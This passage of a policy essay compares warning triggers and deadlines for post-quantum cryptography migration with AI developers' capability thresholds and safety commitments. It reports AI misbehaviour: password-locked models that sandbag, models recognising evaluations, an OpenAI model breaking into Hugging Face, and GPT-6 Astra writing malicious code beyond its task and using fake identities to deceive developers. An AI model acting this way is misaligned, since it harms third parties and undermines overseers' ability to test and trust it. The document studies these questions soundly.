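Gidney, who works on quantum computers at Google, agrees with much of this and rejects the claimed factorings of 21 for the same reason. He differs from Gutmann and Neuhaus over the machines, which they refuse to call computers and call "physics experiments" instead. According to Aaronson in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, the computer scientist Leonid Levin goes further and still considers the whole field a hoax.

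Small demonstrations can also raise false alarms. In 2026 a competition awarded one bitcoin for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a quantum computer. In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, Gidney (2026) reports that a programmer then replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got equally good results. A 15-bit key has so few possible values that guessing and checking is enough to find it. A trigger set at 15 bits would have started a national migration over a result that guessing could produce.

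Gidney recommends watching error correction instead. In a comment on Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, he warns that today's experiments are still too noisy to reveal every problem. If a logical qubit fails once in a thousand rounds, nobody will notice a different fault that occurs once in a million. He will consider the sceptics beaten when basic logical operations fail about once in a trillion, and he puts the chance that some group achieves this before 2030 above 90%.

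Building a few excellent logical qubits would make a better trigger than a factoring record, because sceptics doubt that step and it can't be achieved by luck. But nobody knows how long it would take to get from a few such qubits to more than a thousand. It could take fewer years than a government needs to replace its encryption.

### Acting without a sign

Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, argues that people should stop waiting for a sign. He maintains widely used encryption software and admits that he doesn't understand all the physics in the March papers. He asks, "are you 100% sure a CRQC will NOT exist in 2030?" Given what experts now say, he cannot see how an outsider could put the chance below 1%. He argues that even if such a machine will most likely never appear in anyone's lifetime, users expect better protection than relying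 on that would give them.

Taken literally, the demand for certainty is too strong, since nobody could have been 100% sure about 2020 either. The 1% figure is more useful. Under the best-date formula, the work should be finished when the chance that the threat has arrived reaches 1%, if a year of exposure is 99 times as bad as a year of early protection. That ratio is plausible for software that much of the internet relies on.

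PQShield's *On Quantum Timelines* makes a similar point about the 2029 targets of Google and Cloudflare. The companies can no longer confidently rule out a CRQC by then, but neither predicts one, and nobody outside knows whether they put the chance at 1% or 10%. PQShield sells post-quantum products, so it benefits when customers are worried, but its reading of the two companies is careful.

Aaronson's warning has become stronger too. In April 2026 he wrote that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction were telling him that a code-breaking machine ought to be possible by around 2029. He trusts their judgement above his own and adds, "I'm not a timing guy." Private conversations like these can justify more caution, but they cannot serve as a trigger because outsiders cannot check them.

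Valsorda has also made a bet with another cryptographer, Matthew Green, on whether quantum computers will break current encryption before mathematicians break its replacement. Each takes one of these risks seriously enough to stake money on it happening first. According to Hall's *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, the loser will pay a charity by the end of 2040.

### When progress becomes secret

Governments may miss a capability trigger if researchers stop publishing their progress. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Frisch had published work on nuclear fission in *Nature* a year earlier, but he and Peierls sent this estimate through military channels. Aaronson recalled this in late 2025 and predicted that researchers would eventually stop publishing estimates of what it takes to break real encryption, adding that they might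 have stopped already.

A few months later, Babbush and colleagues published the number of qubits and operations but kept the circuit itself secret. To support their numbers, they supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. Their program tested the hidden circuit on 9,000 random inputs, and the proof shows that the circuit passed.

PQShield thinks this confirms Aaronson's prediction, but it does so only in part, because Google published the estimate, which is what a trigger needs. Babbush and colleagues argue that estimates must stay public, since people who think an attack is harder than it is will be tempted to wait. Aaronson and Valsorda both doubt that hiding the circuit will help for long, because other researchers now know that a smaller one exists and will look for it.

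A secret CRQC would be a worse problem than a secret method. Babbush and colleagues expect companies to reveal less as they get closer to a commercial product, and they expect latecomers to catch up quickly, perhaps by using stolen designs. The public might first learn that a CRQC exists when someone uses it to steal cryptocurrency.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) repeated a 2023 estimate that gave a 50% chance of a secret machine breaking 2,048-bit RSA by 2029 and a public one doing so by 2032. If those dates are about right, secrecy shortens any warning by about three years. A sign that appears six years before the public machine would appear only three years before the secret one, too late for a migration that takes five years. Signs from quantum hardware also wouldn't warn of attacks by ordinary computers, such as those exploiting the cryptographic weaknesses that AI systems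 found in 2026.

### How a test can miss what an AI model can do

An AI developer can test its own model at any time. But a dangerous-capability evaluation shows only what the model did in that test, and the model may be able to do more.

One reason is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the model to perform at its best. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Anyone testing such a model without the password would have underrated it. A little further training on a few good examples often restored the full ability. Someone who stole a model's weights could do such training, so a developer that tests only with ordinary prompts may miss abilities that the thief could bring out.

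Tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Suppose one model correctly answers 95% of the questions in a biology test and its successor answers 97%. The successor might be slightly better or vastly better, and the test can't show which. Developers can write harder questions, but that takes time, and at first there is no record of what a given score on the new test means in practice.

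A third problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models a mixture of test material and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, against 0.92 for humans. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily cheat on it. But if a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass, and its developer won't learn how it behaves the rest of the time.

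These weaknesses matter for companies' safety claims. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards or the training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

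If limited ability is the main protection, each better model weakens that protection. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) tracks this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, and METR estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

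Suppose a company sets its alarm at 27 hours and believes the danger starts at 100 hours (both thresholds are invented). Going from 27 to 100 hours takes log₂(100/27) = 1.9 doublings, or 6.8 months at METR's rate. If the company tests every six months, it may have less than one month left to build safeguards. With the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, it would have had at least seven months.

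Long tasks are also expensive to test. Finding out that a task takes 27 hours means paying a skilled person for more than three working days, and one attempt at one task is not enough. As models improve, each measurement takes longer to prepare and stays useful for less time.

### When Anthropic could not rule it out

Sometimes a developer strengthens its safeguards before it knows whether its model has the capability that requires them. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards. It had released all its earlier models under the second. The third level, ASL-3, added stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

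In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it activated the protections for Opus 4 without having established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

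This trigger depends on doubt about whether the model is safe, and the ratio that gave the best fixed date also shows how much doubt is enough. If *c* is the loss from unnecessary safeguards and *h* the loss from missing ones, the company should act once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds *c*/(*c* + *h*). Waiting for proof would be a mistake unless unnecessary safeguards cause far greater losses than missing ones. But "cannot rule out" might mean 2% or 40%, and a company that does not give a number can change its threshold later without anyone noticing.

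A laboratory study suggests that the alarm may have come early. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks with real equipment, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the set, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not significant. Written plans can improve greatly without making people better at practical lab work, such as keeping cells alive.

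The trial does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had really doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The novices with AI did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though this too could have been chance.

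The trial was also slow. Its results appeared in February 2026 and described models from mid-2025, which developers had already replaced. A trial in a real laboratory gives much better evidence than a quiz, but its results arrive too late to inform the release of any model that comes out before the trial ends. Developers can use the results to check whether their faster tests measure the right thing.

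By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

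His doubt is a serious problem for safety margins, which assume that a model passes through a warning zone before it reaches the dangerous level. If ability jumps from well below the zone to well above it, testing today's model gives no warning about the next one. The developer can still test the next model and hold it back from release, but that helps only if the model does no harm in the meantime, and OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing.

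### Which signs people can rely on

If someone claims to have factored a large number, anyone can check by multiplying the two primes together. But a government with a working quantum computer has strong reasons to keep it secret. AI developers also know more about their models than they publish, and METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public. However, a government can order a developer within its borders to let inspectors in, which it cannot do with a foreign intelligence agency.

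AI's general progress is also smoother than progress in quantum computing. METR's time horizon has risen steadily enough to help a company decide how often to test, though it can't show where on the curve a particular danger lies. The number of qubits needed for an attack has fallen in large, irregular steps, and factoring records may stay near zero until shortly before they matter. Error-correction results are the best public sign of progress towards a CRQC, but the delay between them and an attack is unknown.

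The threats differ most in how much warning they require. A developer can hold back its own model, so a test result the day before release can still be early enough. A country replacing its encryption needs years of warning, and a public sign of a CRQC may not come that early.

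## Keeping to the rule when it becomes costly

A protective rule is easy to announce but becomes hard to keep when the deadline is near or a test suggests that a model has crossed the threshold. By then, somebody usually has a plausible reason to ask for more time.

### How browsers retired SHA-1

NIST first told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010, then extended the deadline by three years. Most websites were outside NIST's authority. They get their certificates from certificate authorities, companies that browsers trust to check who owns a site, so the browser makers had to set their own deadline.

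In November 2013, Microsoft set deadlines for ending the use of SHA-1 certificates. Certificate authorities would have to stop issuing them from 1 January 2016, and Windows would reject them a year later. In 2014 Google began adding warnings to Chrome for sites whose SHA-1 certificates would expire after the 2017 deadline, so the sites' owners faced some of the consequences about two years early.

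In 2015 Symantec, a large certificate authority, proposed issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year. That October, researchers broke the core of SHA-1 and estimated that a full collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint, would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. Symantec soon withdrew its proposal. The browser makers still allowed a few exceptions. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, let Symantec issue a handful of SHA-1 certificates in 2016 for a payments company whose card terminals could not handle anything newer.

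The end came quickly:

- On 25 January 2017 Google released a version of Chrome that rejected public SHA-1 certificates. Mozilla had begun phasing them out of Firefox the day before.
- On 23 February researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.
- On 24 February Mozilla finished its phase-out.
- On 9 May Microsoft blocked the certificates in its own browsers, more than four months after the date it had chosen.

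Chrome's cut-off came 29 days before the collision, partly by luck, since nobody in 2013 knew when the attack would succeed. The deadline for issuing certificates left a wider margin. To exploit a collision, a forger has to get an authority to sign a harmless certificate with the same fingerprint as a malicious one, and public authorities were supposed to have stopped signing with SHA-1 almost 14 months before the collision. The 2017 collision was also too limited for most forgeries of this kind, and researchers demonstrated a more flexible one in 2020. Ending issuance early would not give the same protection against a CRQC, because an attacker could use one to derive the private key behind a certificate issued years before.

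Site owners did most of the work, because they had to replace their certificates. The browser makers that enforced the date only had to ship an update and put up with some complaints. They didn't need a court to enforce it, because their browsers showed a full-page warning to anyone visiting a site that ignored the date.

### A European deadline that moved

The European Union's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The makers of these systems would have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Makers of AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, had until August 2027 to comply.

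Six days before the first deadline, an amendment took effect that moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and several member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year pause.

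The delay gave the makers and users of these systems 16 more months, or 12 for AI built into products. Some gained more, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 can therefore avoid duties that would have covered it under the old date. Job applicants and borrowers lost protection, and companies that prepared on time had spent money that slower competitors had not.

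Postponing may still have been sensible, since enforcing duties that nobody yet knew how to meet would have caused confusion. But the dates were easier to move than the one for SHA-1. When Symantec asked for another year, researchers could estimate how much an attack would cost, whereas nobody could name an event that would follow from starting the AI Act's duties in 2027 instead of 2026. The harm from a bad hiring tool is spread over many people, most of whom will never learn why they were turned down.

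### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented retreat from a capability trigger is Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed most of the promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025):

| Promise | Before version 3.0 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Required | Kept: Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections |
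| Delay a model until its safeguards are adequate | Required, whatever rivals did | Conditional: only for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Meet the higher safety levels planned for more capable models | Required, though Anthropic had left those levels largely undefined | Dropped as a promise: now a recommendation to the whole industry |
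| Match a competitor's better safeguard if it costs no more | No such promise | New: a "significant effort", but not necessarily a delay |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead of its rivals also ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic had made smaller changes in 2025, as its models approached the threshold for ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. In May, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that few employees could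 steal one. Anthropic may well be right, but a company about to be held to a standard is badly placed to judge whether that standard is too strict.

Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers against weapons-related requests, and says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. It expected the higher levels to be much harder. RAND describes one of its security standards, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible", and meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic kept its promise while that was manageable, then rewrote it before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been ruinous.

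Anthropic gave two other reasons. Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, so it had a weak case for persuading other companies or governments to act. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped in 2023. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

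Competition was another reason Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says the situation in which pausing alone would backfire "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a problem it predicted.

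Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments since 2023, led the rewriting at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he took "significant responsibility" for the change, which he had been pushing for about a year. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. He also conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was to blame. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

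Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Others expect Anthropic to keep making some effort, as long as it does not interfere much with business.

Karnofsky is right about the promise's wording, but the critics have the stronger argument about its purpose. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because employees, competitors and legislators can rely on it when pausing becomes expensive. If Anthropic meant to pause only when its rivals were careful too, it could have made that its main promise in 2023. Such promises still have some value, since this one produced the ASL-3 safeguards.

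The new version relies more on deadlines. Besides the regular risk reports, Anthropic promises an outside review of its compliance about once a year and quarterly updates to its board on reported breaches. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development. These goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Outsiders can easily see whether a report is late, but a company can publish every report on time and still release a dangerous model.

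### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given themselves similar exceptions. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a model with a comparable dangerous capability and weaker protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The February 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework has a looser clause, under which the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether similar organisations adopt them too.

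When nobody knows what other companies are doing, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place by default, but Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply. One reckless developer could still lower the standard for all three companies.

The clauses address a real problem. If a rival has already released a model that coaches novices through making a weapon, one company's refusal to sell a similar model protects few people. The encryption deadlines need no such clause, because a bank that moves to post-quantum cryptography protects its own data even if its competitors do nothing.

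### Two delays at OpenAI

In August 2026, a written trigger delayed OpenAI's Astra, a model that turned out to be Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first warning on 7 August, and the company's framework then required it to slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

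OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delay to GPT-6 Astra itself was short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release, with stronger protections, on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

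Days before OpenAI's mid-August announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which still had a general rule requiring a halt, slowed down, while Anthropic, which had dropped its rule, carried on. This is consistent with the view that written triggers matter, but the two companies also had different models and had suffered different incidents. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, but it says the new version will extend beyond the old one, so the rewrite won't necessarily weaken it.

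The second delay came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what users had authorised and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

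This decision looks like it was based on judgement rather than a written trigger. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, but not a tendency to deceive users. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for showing that a training run is safe and said that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI may have had an internal pass mark, but the public had none to check the decision against.

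An advantage of judgement is that a company can hold back a model for a fault that nobody thought to write into a rule. But if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same scores, it would probably not have broken any public promise. It also gave up fairly little by holding the model back, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The timing may have made the decision easier too. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, at a time of new pressure on companies to answer for how people could abuse their models.

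### Who pays and who judges

A simple model helps to compare these cases. Suppose a company cares only about its own costs. Complying on time costs it *K*, and *P* is what it loses if it gets caught breaking the rule, including fines, customers and staff. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders notice the breach, and *r* the chance that someone relaxes the rule before the company pays for breaking it. The company complies if:

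- *q* × (1 − *r*) × *P* > *K*

With a fixed date, *q* is close to 1 as long as the rule is based on something people can check, such as whether a router supports the new algorithms. The weak point is *r*. Suppose a company would have to spend €2 million to prepare for a deadline and pay a €10 million penalty for missing it. If it puts the chance of a postponement at 50%, it expects to lose €5 million by waiting, so it prepares. At 90%, it expects to lose only €1 million, so it waits. Waiting becomes the better choice once the company puts the chance above 80%.

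Those expectations can make a postponement more likely, because the legislature has a stronger reason to grant one when many companies expect a delay and so do not prepare. Companies that watched the AI Act's dates move in 2026 may reasonably put *r* higher next time, including for the British and American encryption deadlines. A date is harder to postpone when it is backed by evidence of danger. After the 2015 estimate of the price of attacking SHA-1, anyone who wanted to keep using it for another year had to argue against that evidence.

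When a company judges for itself whether a capability trigger has been met, *q* can be very low. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million in sales, and the fine for missing safeguards is 3% of its $20 billion turnover, or $600 million. If nobody can relax the rule, the developer complies only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above one in six. If the fine were $1 million, it would not comply even if certain to be caught, unless it feared losing more than the fine.

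A company can fail to apply its capability trigger even if nobody lies. If a test leaves a 40% chance that a model is over the threshold, staff who have worked for months towards a launch will find it easy to focus on the other 60%. The company also controls who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times story that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

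Employees can also push a developer to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. A developer is badly harmed when it loses the people who build its models, even if no regulator is involved. But Freedman also expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking alignment from inside a company to affect how long such efforts last. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

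### What outside evaluators and laws can change

Outside evaluators raise *q*. After GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI called it the world's most intelligent and aligned model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested it in a simulation of that summer's hacking incidents. According to Transformer, the model wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside its task and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. Readers who had only OpenAI's own results would have been much more reassured. OpenAI still made the decision to release.

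Outside evaluators now have better access to AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that the company had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Evaluators inside a company can see evidence that would never reach a public report, such as the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

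These arrangements are mostly voluntary. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that could greatly speed up research. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. They may publish their criticisms but cannot stop a release. A company that disliked its evaluators could also decline to renew their access, although it would then have to explain why.

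Laws can increase *P* and take some decisions away from the company. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with billions in revenue, the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. The EU can impose much heavier penalties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month.

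The California law requires a developer to follow its own framework but lets it change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the developer still controls *r*. The duty to follow the framework also gives lawyers a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the document that regulators will read. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while its voluntary framework covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its scaling policy. The most demanding promises may therefore be the hardest for a regulator to enforce.

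A legislature could write the threshold into law and let an inspector decide whether a model has crossed it. The developer could then no longer judge its own model or rewrite the rule. It could still lobby the legislature to change the rule, as European companies did before the AI Act's deadlines moved.

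## Changing the dates when new evidence arrives

Lobbying can move a date, and officials can also bring one forward because the threat seems nearer, as they did with encryption in 2026. In January, the main American and British schedules still ended in 2035. By 5 December, the US government had set earlier dates for its most sensitive civilian systems, and two AI companies had promised to replace their own encryption by the middle of 2027.

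### Earlier targets in March and June

On 25 March, Google set a 2029 deadline for completing its move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the new date to progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and to new estimates of how large a quantum computer an attack would need. Google also hoped that a public target would encourage other companies to move faster. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, is also aiming for 2029.

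Google also reordered its work to prioritize signatures and other ways of proving identity. Replacing signatures could wait while a CRQC seemed far away, but if one might exist in the early 2030s and the replacement takes several years, the work has to start now.

On 22 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. It gave each agency 30 days to name someone to lead its migration and required NIST to complete a trial migration of some of its own systems by the end of 2027. Two days later Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum instructing agencies how to carry out the order. This memorandum is M-26-15, which NIST's final timetable supports.

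### What moved to 2030 and what stayed at 2035

The new dates for civilian agencies depend on how sensitive a system is and what it uses cryptography for:

| Civilian federal systems | PQC for agreeing on keys | PQC for signatures |
|---|---|---|
| High-value assets and high-impact systems | End of 2030 | End of 2031 |
| Other systems with highly sensitive data, or especially vulnerable to a CRQC | 2030 | 2031 |
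| All remaining systems | 2035 | 2035 |

High-value assets are information and systems that the government has selected for extra protection. A system is high-impact if a loss of secrecy, accuracy or availability would do especially serious damage. The order covers only these two groups. Vought added the second row. National security systems follow the NSA's separate dates.

Under the order, even the most sensitive federal systems have until the end of 2031 to replace their signatures, and the remaining systems keep the 2035 date. Otto was therefore wrong to report in December that the order had moved the mandatory deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The 2035 date had also never been mandatory for civilian agencies, since Biden had only made it a goal.

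The mistake is easy to make, because Vought also gave agencies the general objective of "mitigating as much quantum risk as feasible by December 31, 2030". This is Biden's 2022 goal with the deadline moved up five years, and "feasible" is as vague as it was then. The last phase of Vought's plan still runs to 2035, and it lets agencies consider the risk to each system and which products they can buy.

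Some contractors may have to finish adopting post-quantum cryptography (PQC) five years before some of the agencies they work for. Trump told officials to propose a purchasing rule by 19 December 2026. The rule would require certain contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including those for PQC, by the end of 2030.

Trump's order replaced a vague goal for the sensitive systems with a verifiable requirement. But like Biden's memorandum, it depends on funding from Congress and gives nobody a right to sue over a missed date.

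Trump did not say what evidence had changed the government's mind. The order mentions the threat from large quantum computers and the danger of harvesting, both of which Biden had described in 2022. Vought wrote that steady progress might produce a CRQC "in the coming decade". The March estimates may have influenced the decision, but neither document cites them.

The best-date formula shows how much the judgement behind the signature date has changed. On the lower of the two curves Shaw fitted to the 2025 expert survey, the chance of a CRQC reaches 10% in about 2031. Under the formula, finishing then is right if a year of exposure to forgery is nine times as bad as a year of early protection. The 2035 date implied that it was only 1 to 2.6 times as bad.

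### The warning in December

On 2 December the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography now in use. The NSA did not name the algorithms.

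The same day, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* assured the public that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". ONCD is the Office of the National Cyber Director, and CISA is the agency that helps protect civilian networks. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes a "strange tension" in the NSA's information.

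Long lead times remove most of that tension. If an attack will become practical in five years and replacing the equipment takes six, the owner is already a year late, even though there is no immediate threat. The NSA also advised mostly preparatory work. It told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise their certificate systems, decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, and adopt TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections. An existing rule already required new purchases to comply from 1 January 2027, which was 30 days away.

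Britain's NCSC also called for urgent action, but in line with its existing timelines. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and most others to take "a measured approach", according to Otto.

On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected it to concern national security agencies rather than criminals, and said that PQC already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

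The NCSC kept its dates but became firmer about them. In 2025 it had called them "indicative timelines" and had allowed organisations to tolerate the risk to an individual system. Whitehouse has since said, "These aren't optional," and rejected the argument that a CRQC might never appear. The NCSC added no new penalty, but a British company that had planned to ignore the 2035 date now has less justification for doing so.

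On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they changed |
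|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google | Set its own target of 2029 |
| 22 June | President Trump | Set dates of 2030 and 2031 for the most sensitive civilian systems |
| 24 June | Budget office | Added more sensitive systems and left 2035 for the rest |
| 2 December | NSA | Called for immediate acceleration |
| 2 December | NCSC | Called for urgent action but kept its dates |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Moved their own migrations to the first half of 2027 |

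### Guessing what the companies found

Outsiders had to work out from the NSA's advice which algorithms were at risk. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys is probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thought RSA and longer elliptic-curve keys might serve as a stopgap, partly because the NSA still allowed them for some purposes.

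Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already specified those stronger algorithms in earlier guidance and would probably have listed them with or without a new attack. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Hurst's caution about the wording seems right, and he also points out that the advice is to replace both either way.

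Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum method would not be a significant threat without great progress in building quantum computers, and nobody had mentioned such progress. Whitehouse refused to say whether quantum computers were involved, so this remains a reasonable guess.

If Valsorda is right, one of the main assumptions behind the schedules has failed. Planners could postpone post-quantum signatures because they assumed that forging a signature required a CRQC, which is large, expensive and hard to build. An attack on ordinary computers might need only software and a lot of processing time, so there may be no new machine to detect once someone has worked out the method. Valsorda therefore says post-quantum authentication has gone "from a later thing to a now thing".

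### The lattice results are a separate matter

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto connected the warning with these papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the private discoveries are unrelated to them. The private discoveries concern algorithms that organisations are trying to replace with lattice-based ones.

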